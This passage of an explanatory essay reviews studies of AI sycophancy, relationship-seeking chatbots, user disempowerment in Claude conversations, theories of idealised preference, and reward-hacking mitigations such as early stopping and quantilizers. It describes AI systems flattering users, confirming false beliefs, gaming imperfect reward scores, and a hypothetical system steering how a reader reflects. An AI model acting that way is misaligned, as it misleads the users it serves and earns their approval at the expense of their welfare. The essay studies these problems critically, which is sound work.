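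Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation study of interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These results don't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured different things. But they make it more likely that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from disapproval encouraging people to apologise, and not only from approval discouraging them.

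### A warmer AI for a month

An AI model can also win approval by acting like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this in two trials with 3,534 people in Britain (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and takes a personal interest in the user.

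The researchers worked with Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's downloadable model. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, and added λ times this pattern while the model wrote its answers. With λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, with λ = 1 it is extremely warm, and with λ = −1 it is cold and formal. They used five versions across this range. The median AI model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale.

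In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics and others discussed British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold versions rose by about 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

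A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate the appeal of warmth almost threefold, but would still be right that people preferred the warm versions, which were ahead even at the end of the month.

Each week, participants also reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged six points higher with the warm versions. It rose for everyone during the month, and faster with warmer versions. Users of the warm versions became more interested in future AI companionship, although they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by.

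Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as wanting that grows while liking fades, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. The pattern here is much milder, as the warm versions lost only about three points out of 100 in engagement over the month. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Feeling sad about losing the AI is also not quite the same as being driven to seek it out.

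The researchers also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less could be showing early signs of dependence. But this figure includes users of all five versions, even the coldest, and many people would show this pattern by chance. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect about 28% to show both. The actual share was lower because wanting and liking mostly moved together.

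Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. Warmth raised the frequency of the pattern from roughly 21% to 25%, or about one more person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When people also used the warm version for emotional conversations, the increase was one more person for every 11.

Kirk and colleagues measured participants' health with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social contact before and after the month. Warmth had no detectable effect. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so an average benefit or harm of any practical size over four weeks is very unlikely. For social health the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

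The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But those who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people in the other trial, who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit without being harmed. This suggestion is tentative, because they did not assign people to the two trials at random.

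The main finding on health is therefore that people gained nothing, though it doesn't show that they lost anything. Like the result of the longer sycophancy trial, this fits the version of the claim in which the benefit to people stops rising. A hedonist might count a small gain, since people's mood was 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage faded too.

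Ratings, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more warmth was not always more popular either. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. Training a model like this one to get the highest ratings would make it only somewhat warmer than the typical model of 2025. This peak may not generalise, though, because it comes from one way of making one model warmer, and a more capable model might be warmer without putting people off.

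### Chatbots and loneliness

Kirk's participants were a cross-section of British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Chatbots might do more for lonely people. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes research on Replika, which its makers market as a "friend who always listens". Kirk and colleagues also cite earlier work that found less loneliness and better mood among users of AI companions.

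Such findings can be correct even if a month of use leaves people's health unchanged. Someone can feel less lonely for an hour after a good conversation and be just as lonely a week later. People are also likely to install a companion app when they are lonelier than usual, and many of them would soon feel better anyway, another case of regression to the mean. Researchers need a comparison group to separate this recovery from the effect of the app.

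*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways for four weeks. Some typed and others spoke to it, and the topics also varied. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness or the other outcomes.

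But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. If we treat time spent with a chatbot as a measure of approval, as platforms do with feeds, then the people who approved of it more were doing less well. This could be because heavy use isolates people, or because people who are already isolated turn to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues randomised how people used the chatbot but not how much, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. The trial therefore doesn't establish any of the three versions of the claim.

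Smaller trials are unlikely to settle the matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomised 183 people. With that many people in two equal groups, a trial would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, whose title summarises its result.

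### High ratings in real conversations

In all these trials, researchers decided how the AI would behave or how people would use it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as people ending up with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, of three kinds:

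- Reality distortion, for example when the assistant confirms a user's belief that government agencies are following them.
- Value judgment distortion, for example when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the assistant's verdict.
- Action distortion, for example when a user has the assistant write all their messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

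Some conversations also showed signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 0.018%, users had done something that went against their values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and later came back to say they regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always return to say so.

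Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of over 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table shows how often users gave a thumbs-up, compared with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
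| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Ratings were much lower when people had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its judgment and come to regret it. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. The result still suggests that later ratings could correct some of the error in immediate ones.

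Delayed ratings would not solve the problem of false beliefs, because a longer delay helps only with mistakes that people come to recognise. Most users who had adopted a false belief still believed it, so they had no reason to mark the assistant down. Someone who thinks the assistant has helped them uncover a plot will probably give it another thumbs-up if asked again next month.

The high ratings do not show that users preferred these answers to better ones, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, and 80% of those in which the assistant passes judgment on someone's partner. Training on ratings would discourage these judgments if an answer that helped users think the matter through would have got 85%, and encourage them if it would have got 60%. As with flattery,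 the effect of training depends on the gap in reward between two answers to the same user.

The study has other limits. Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Some people who ask for a verdict or a script may be content to defer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Potential for disempowerment also isn't the same as harm. The study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the trials do. It shows that people often approve of conversations that could go badly for them, and that some did go badly, but not whether conversations that people rate more highly do them less good.

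### Why the results differ

The studies look less contradictory once we compare what each of them measured.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Length of exposure | Main measures of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving and disapproving AI | One reply or conversation | Willingness to repair a conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI, and no AI | 12 conversations in three weeks | Wellbeing, humility, social satisfaction |
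| Kirk and colleagues | Five levels of warmth | About 20 conversations in four weeks | Emotional and social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using a chatbot | Four weeks | Loneliness and related outcomes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Flagged conversations and the average | Single conversations | Signs of false belief or regret |

Researchers found the largest effects when they compared opposite kinds of advice and asked people immediately afterwards about the subject of the advice. They found small or no effects when they compared milder alternatives and asked weeks later about people's lives in general. We would expect this even if bad advice matters, because a month of short weekday conversations takes up less than 1% of a person's waking hours, and depression and loneliness depend on many other things. We can learn little from these trials about someone who talks to an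 AI companion for three hours a day.

Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. If the warm AI had made one person in 1,000 worse off by two standard deviations, the average would have fallen by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for Kirk's trial to detect. The conversations Sharma and colleagues found most alarming were about as rare. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants for safety throughout, which makes severe harm less likely in the trial than in ordinary use.

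The null results on health make it unlikely that moderate use of a warm chatbot noticeably harms the average adult within a month. They are less useful as a defence of rating-based training. If a behaviour raises ratings but has no measurable benefit for people, the ratings are a poor guide to whether developers should add more of it.

None of these studies both varied optimisation pressure and tracked welfare. Kirk and colleagues varied a behaviour directly. They also report that relationship-seeking rose steadily across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. They suspect that training on short-term ratings contributed, but did not test this.

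Sharma and colleagues varied the strength of optimisation in a separate test on 360 invented prompts. They used best-of-N sampling, in which one of Anthropic's reward models chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Selecting by raw thumbs-up ratings might have had a stronger effect, because Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. No users read the answers, so the test can't show how stronger optimisation affects people's welfare.

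A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of one model trained more or less strongly on users' ratings, then track both their ratings and their welfare. Comparing the versions would show which did more good, but researchers would also need a group with no AI to tell whether any version left people worse off than having no assistant.

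## Would careful reflection tell us what is good for people?

Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. Their later judgment was probably a better guide to what was good for them than a thumbs-up at the time would have been. This suggests that a system should aim for what people would endorse on reflection instead of what they approve of immediately. But someone then has to define informed and careful reflection, and explain why the judgment people reach through it should outrank their first one.

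### Wanting to want

"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, compares people addicted to the same drug. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes two of them. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and she wants the second desire to determine what she does. The wanton addict has the same two desires but no preference between them.

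A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. The two addicts may take the same number of doses, so a supplier could not tell them apart by counting doses, but only the unwilling addict wishes she were not moved to take the drug.

It isn't obvious why the second-order desire should take priority. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) points out that both are just desires. The second-order one may even deserve less weight, as in Heathwood's example of someone whose strict upbringing leaves them wishing to avoid harmless pleasures. We could ask whether the person wants to have that wish, but then we could ask the same about that further desire. Frankfurt thought a person could end this series of questions by committing decisively to one of the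 desires, but people can commit decisively to a mistake.

If the unwilling addict wrongly believed that the drug protected her from cancer, she might want to want it. Second-order desires therefore need correcting for ignorance, just as ordinary ones do.

### Asking a better-informed self

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. He did not accept this idea in the end, but it influenced John Rawls, who held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

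Richard Brandt described a procedure for correcting desires called cognitive psychotherapy, the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy, since his present reluctance might not survive it.

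Peter Railton's version, in "Facts and Values" (1986), adds a step. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and calls the result A+. On this account, as Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* explains, what is good for A is whatever A+ would want A to want, not what A+ wants for itself.

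The extra step matters because A+ and A need different things. Suppose A is the guest beside the bowl of crisps. A+ has perfect self-control and could sit there all evening without trouble. But A+ knows that A will keep eating, so A+ might want A to prefer a chair across the room. If we asked only what A+ would do in A's place, we would get advice that A can't follow.

Railton calls such desires objective interests, and on his account they depend on natural facts and not on anyone's opinion (Zhuang, 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*). There can be a truth about what A+ would want even if nobody ever meets A+. Philosophers call accounts like Railton's full-information or ideal-advisor theories, and Loeb (1995) called them "enormously popular".

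Like Harsanyi's theory, these theories correct people's choices without appealing to anyone else's values. They work best for mistakes about means, such as Ron's choice of medicine, and less well for disputes about ends. If the grass-counter is already fully informed, A+ would presumably want him to keep counting.

### Can one advisor judge every life?

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no single viewpoint can take in all the lives a person might lead. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a similar problem, using the example of choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each choice would turn the chooser into a different person, with different loves and hates, who would come to value some of the activities it involved.

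An advisor who compares a devout life with a secular one has to know what each is like for the person living it. The experience of a devout life includes believing, and perhaps never having seriously considered anything else. An advisor who also vividly knows the secular life can't have that experience while comparing the two.

Sobel considered an advisor who lives each life in turn with no memory of the others, and remembers them all at the end. This advisor never has to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. But the advisor still has to judge from some final state of mind, and someone who has lost their faith may be embarrassed by remembered devotion that a believer would find precious.

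Defenders of the theory can reply that most choices don't require such a wide view. To choose between two handfuls of crisps and forty handfuls, the guest only needs to compare two ways one evening could go, and almost any informed version of the guest could do that. The objection is much more serious for choices about careers, religion or children, which may also be the choices people most want advice about.

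Even if one advisor could compare every life, the person being advised might have no reason to listen. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. This connection is also a large part of the appeal of desire theories. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, notes that they explain why well-being is good for the person who has it, since getting what we want matters to us. An advisor with vastly different knowledge and powers may no longer care about what the person cares about. Sobel suggested that such an advisor might even see the person's ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think the person better off dead.

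In a more cheerful example, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines performing a computation whose appeal he can't explain to the present Joe, except that it is a bit like happiness. Galaxy Joe warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or gone badly wrong.

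One could restrict the advisor to improvements that the person already wants. Beaulieu (1997) makes a related reply to Rosati, who objects that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu answers that someone's ideals are among those motivations. If the unwilling addict's ideal is to be free of the drug, an advisor who keeps that ideal still speaks for her. This works well for people whose ideals are clear, but less well for people torn between two ideals.

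The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty about real people in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main examples are having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. People who have never had a child can't fully imagine what it will be like for them, and as parents they may value things they don't care about now.

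Other people's reports help, but if nearly all vampires say they are glad they changed, that may be only because becoming a vampire made them like being one. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover the new life and the new preferences that come with it. That seems a reasonable way to decide whether to have a child, but two careful people could answer differently without either being mistaken.

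### When the answer depends on the route

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is more concerned with how a system would get from today's people to their better-informed selves than with the single, finished advisor discussed so far. His proposal is for an extremely powerful AI, but he starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, since Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

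The proposal extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, because the idea would horrify a less hateful Fred.

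Yudkowsky names three things that can make such a prediction less reliable:

- Spread, when the outcome is unpredictable. Fred might become any of several different people, who would want different things.
- Muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other. Fred might not want a banana if he had one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance, when the present person would struggle to understand the answer. Fred would accept the point about the box at once, but might need years of education to follow some others.

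He trusts our unimaginably advanced selves more to forbid things than to recommend them. If they would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks that may be no reason to fill our lives with it, but is probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy it. For humanity as a whole, he wants the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. He would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

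Careful reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on the order in which they learn things. This is a bigger problem than it may seem, because each conclusion can be stable. In a small invented model, someone torn between living in the city and living in the country starts with one reason for each. The chance that their next book favours the city equals the share of their reasons that already do, and each book adds one reason for the side it supports. That share always settles, and it hardly moves after several hundred books, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. An observer would see a firm conviction based on wide reading, although the same person could easily have reached the opposite one.

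If the person starts with nine reasons for the city and one for the country, they will end up mainly in favour of the city about 99.8% of the time. So in this model, reflection is arbitrary for someone who starts out torn but dependable for someone who starts with a clear leaning. Requiring everyone to read every book would remove this source of variation, but Carlsmith notes that people might still end up in different places after taking in the same facts, because an early book changed how they responded to later ones.

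Carlsmith also asks who decides which kind of reflection counts. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would call it an insight. Complete information doesn't settle whether the ideal self should read the novel, because the altruist may already know exactly what effect it would have.

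People's present attitudes are an unreliable guide to how they should reflect, because people are often unsure how they want to reflect and some would choose methods that locked in their errors. Letting their ideal selves decide instead requires knowing which ideal selves to ask. An ideal self's approval of the process that produced it is weak evidence that the process was good. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

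Carlsmith considers two responses, and both have some force. Different methods of reflection may mostly lead to the same conclusions, and if they don't, they may still agree on a great deal. For example, none of his plausible ideal selves wants to spend his life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. Where a person's ideal selves disagree, he thinks the person can consult them as advisors but has to choose, and that this choice partly creates the person's values instead of discovering them.

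If that is true, then for some questions a system has nothing to predict until the person has decided. Someone who thinks values exist independently of anyone's attitudes will disagree and say that at most one of these selves is right.

### Words that work for ordinary lives

Even if everybody reflected in the same way, they might be reflecting on different things. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argues that a word such as "happiness" covers several features that usually go together. According to the article he discusses, Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people how good their lives are, Latin American countries when the question is how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when it is how meaningful their lives are.

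Happiness is still a useful idea. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Alexander suggests that children learn the word from clear cases like these, in which one person is better off on every feature of happiness. Such cases don't teach them how much each feature counts. So two people can use the word in the same way for years and discover that they mean different things by it only when someone asks whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

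Suppose one person gives enjoyment 60% of the weight and meaning 40%, and another does the reverse. If the two features follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.63, they will agree about which of two randomly chosen lives is happier about 94% of the time. Now suppose a system can design lives, with ten points to divide between enjoyment and meaning. The first person would put all ten into enjoyment, and the second would put them all into meaning. Each would give their own favourite a score of 6 and the other's a 4.

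They hardly ever disagreed before, but they disagree about exactly the lives that a strong optimiser would offer them. This example has an easy compromise, since both would give a life with five points of each a score of 5. But training a system on either person's judgments about ordinary lives would do little to make it offer that life.

Alexander thinks the problem is worse for morality. Under most moral theories, people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. At the extreme, though, the best outcome might be a universe filled with drugged rats under a theory that values only pleasure, or endless songs of praise under a religious theory. Each outcome would fall far short by the other theory's standard. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops and then head to opposite ends of the map, so a passenger can't tell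 from the shared stops which line they are on.

The same division can occur within one person. Alexander says his own morality amounts to following all the lines at once, so where they separate, every destination seems wrong to him.

A feed that chooses among existing articles, or an assistant that helps with an awkward email, mostly operates where what people like is also good for them. The problem grows as systems gain the power to reshape a person's tastes, friendships and daily life.

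### Do meaning and enjoyment conflict in ordinary life?

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey objects that the features don't go together even in ordinary cases. He says that positive emotion and meaning are "perfectly negatively correlated", so people must give up one to get the other. His examples include a company founder who describes almost unbearable stress but has never been so passionate about work, and Vietnam veterans who hated the war but also secretly loved it.

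There is some evidence against him. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, surveyed 397 adults over a month. People answered three questions about how happy they were and three similarly worded questions about how meaningful they found their lives. The two ratings correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another.

These questions asked about happiness in general, while Guzey's claim is about positive emotion. But participants also estimated what percentage of the time they felt good, which is closer to what he means. Baumeister and colleagues report that, among equally happy people, this estimate had a correlation of only 0.06 with meaning. Working backwards from their figures gives a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 when happiness is not held equal. People who feel good more often therefore tend to find their lives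 more meaningful.

Other results from the same study could easily seem to support Guzey. The table shows correlations with happiness among people whose lives were equally meaningful, and with meaning among people who were equally happy.

| | Happiness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | −0.47 | +0.18 |
| Time spent worrying | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Number of negative events in life | −0.38 | +0.18 |
| Tries to help people in need | −0.06 | +0.23 |
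| Parents' time spent looking after children | −0.06 | +0.21 |

These figures relate each feature to happiness with meaning held fixed, and to meaning with happiness held fixed, so they exaggerate how far the two conflict in practice. Without the adjustment, helping people in need correlated positively with both happiness (0.11) and meaning (0.24). Working backwards from the adjusted figures for stress in the same way suggests a correlation with meaning of about −0.2, so more stressed people found their lives slightly less meaningful overall. Stress goes with more meaning only when we compare people who are equally happy.

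The study has weaknesses. Participants decided for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant, and The Psychologist says the findings are specific to North America. People who tend to give high ratings would have done so on both sets of questions, which would inflate the correlation. But only a very large bias could turn a perfect negative correlation into one of 0.63, so Guzey is almost certainly wrong about ordinary life.

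His examples support Alexander's view better than his own, because soldiers and founders are unusual people for whom happiness and meaning have separated. The table also suggests that a system designing people's lives for happiness alone could keep them happy while removing much of the worry, effort and care for others that go with meaning.

Guzey himself then gives examples of lives with plenty of both enjoyment and meaning, and ends with a better objection, which is that nobody can examine every possible way of living, so people choose the cases that suit their argument. The survey by Baumeister and colleagues covers only lives that people already lead, so we can't infer from it how enjoyment and meaning would relate in lives that a powerful system might create. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about the extremes, whichever of the two writers is right.

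### Reflection as a score

Developers cannot train a system on A+, only on what actual people say after a night's sleep, a discussion with friends or a week's trial. These answers are another approval score with its own error. They are often a better guide than clicks, as in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, but tiredness, vanity and misinformation affect them too.

Some of this error averages out if people reflect more than once. Suppose G has a standard deviation of 1, and a considered answer contains an error that varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a constant error caused by, for example, a mistaken belief, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all of these are normally distributed and independent, a single answer has a correlation of 0.83 with G. The average of nine answers has a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation can't exceed 0.96 however many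 answers the developers collect. When a system picks the best of 1,000 options, the gap between score and good falls from about 0.55 with one answer to 0.19 with nine, but never below 0.14.

Judgments made after careful reflection are a real improvement, but they take time, and no one will make them for millions of answers. Developers would have to train a reward model to predict these judgments, and its errors would add to the ones people make even after reflection.

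A system could also raise its score by influencing how people reflect. In the model of the undecided reader, suppose a system chooses the first eight books and all of them favour the city. The reader then has nine reasons for the city and one against, and the chance of ending up mainly in favour of the city rises from 50% to about 99.8%, even if they choose every later book themselves. All eight books could be accurate. A year later, the reader would sincerely endorse the result and could defend it at length.

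As with the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs, a longer delay would not help, because the reader may never regret the result. If the country would have suited the reader better, the system has gained the reader's approval but harmed them. So reflective endorsement can undergo the same reversal as clicks or ratings, although the reversal is probably harder to cause.

### An unknown target or no target

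When we write L = G + e, we assume that there is a definite amount of good, which the score can differ from. In Fred's case there is a right answer, because the diamond is in box B whatever he thinks, and he can find out by looking. Many questions about welfare also have right answers. It is hard to discover whether a month with a warm chatbot leaves people lonelier, for example, but a bigger and longer trial would bring us closer to the answer.

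There may be nothing to discover for the reader who is torn between city and country. If every reasonable way of reflecting is as good as any other, and half favour the city and half the country, then e has no definite value until somebody chooses a standard. More data would show more precisely how the answers divide, but not which is correct.

Even then, we can say that one option is definitely better for someone than another if it is better on every acceptable account of their good. By this test, a millionaire's life is definitely better than the prisoner's, and doing without the eleventh handful of crisps may be definitely better than eating it. Neither a life of pure enjoyment nor one of pure meaning is definitely better than the other. A system that acted only where the accounts agree could still do people a great deal of good.

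Theories of welfare differ in how much they leave indeterminate. For a hedonist, even the strangest life has a balance of pleasure over pain, so extreme cases are only hard to measure. An objective-list theorist can also say there is a correct answer that people may never find. Alexander accepts that his problem arises only for those who, like him, think morality depends on our own conception of it.

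It is difficult to tell from the outside which situation we are in. If people's considered answers converge as they learn more, that suggests there is something for them to discover. But as Carlsmith notes, their answers might also converge because everyone who encounters the same persuasive but mistaken idea accepts it.

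## Can a system serve people's good without overruling them?

Developers have to train their systems on something, even where careful reflection gives no single answer. They can optimise less strongly for a score they know is flawed, collect a better score, or judge the system by a standard other than what its users prefer. Each option helps with some errors but not others, and someone eventually has to decide when a user's reaction should not count.

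### Stopping early

The simplest way to deal with a reversal is to stop optimising before it happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross. Each world had a true reward and an imperfect one, and the program trained only on the imperfect one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

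We can picture the program's possible behaviours as points in a room, and each reward as a direction. If the directions of the imperfect and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the imperfect reward's direction raises the true reward too. But when the program reaches a wall, it can keep raising the imperfect reward only by moving along the wall, which may lower the true one.

Suppose developers know that the score's direction and the true reward's direction are at most an angle θ apart. A step at an angle φ to the score's direction raises the score at cos φ times the full rate, and could be as much as φ + θ away from the true reward's direction. The step can lower the true reward once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ falls below sin θ. The developers should therefore stop when the score's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the full rate.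 If θ is 30 degrees, they stop when the gain has halved.

This rule prevented every reversal in the experiments, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In about four in five runs there was no reversal to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. The rule also offers no protection if the developers underestimate θ, and nobody knows what θ is for a chatbot's ratings and its users' welfare.

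Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to find the stopping point from data. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both a score and a measure of true quality to calculate how many answers best-of-n sampling should draw. It can also tune λ in a softer version, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so the top-scoring answer is not always chosen. In a simulation where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, tuning λ raised true quality by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n sampling when about 50 or more answers were drawn.

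Khalaf and colleagues state that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows, which would make the peak easy to find. The claim holds if average quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose answers do 1 unit of good if they score in the top half but below the top 1%, or in the top 1 in 100,000. All other answers do none. The expected good is then about 0.49 with one draw, 0.90 with ten, 0.01 with 1,000 and almost 1 with a million.

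A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that HedgeTune needs samples scored for their true quality. They suggest getting those scores from a more expensive reward model or an AI judge. If that judge scores flattery highly, HedgeTune will find the setting that produces the amount of flattery the judge scores highest.

Softer selection has also had mixed results outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that choose physical actions from images and instructions, with 75 candidates for each choice. No single setting did best on both measures under every type of error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

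### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of options, for example the things a person would ordinarily do, weighted by how likely the person is to do them. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top share q of that distribution, such as the top 10%.

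MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the guarantee that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. Picking from the top share q multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

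If scores follow a normal curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| Options the system picks from | Average score | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | None |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

With a correlation of 0.9 between score and good, picking from the top 1% gives an average G of 2.40, while picking the highest-scoring of a million options gives 4.38. When the score turns out to be sound, the guarantee therefore lowers G by an average of 1.98.

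Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model. The best of 1,000 answers scores 3.24 on average, slightly less than the 3.37 that a quantilizer achieves with the same limit on harm. So a modest best-of-n search is fairly cautious by this standard. The guarantee becomes worthless when a system searches billions of options or trains until it produces answers the starting model would almost never have given.

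The guarantee helps most against rare disasters and hardly at all against common faults. If a model flatters users in 30% of its answers, a limit of 10 times that rate still allows it to flatter them in every answer.

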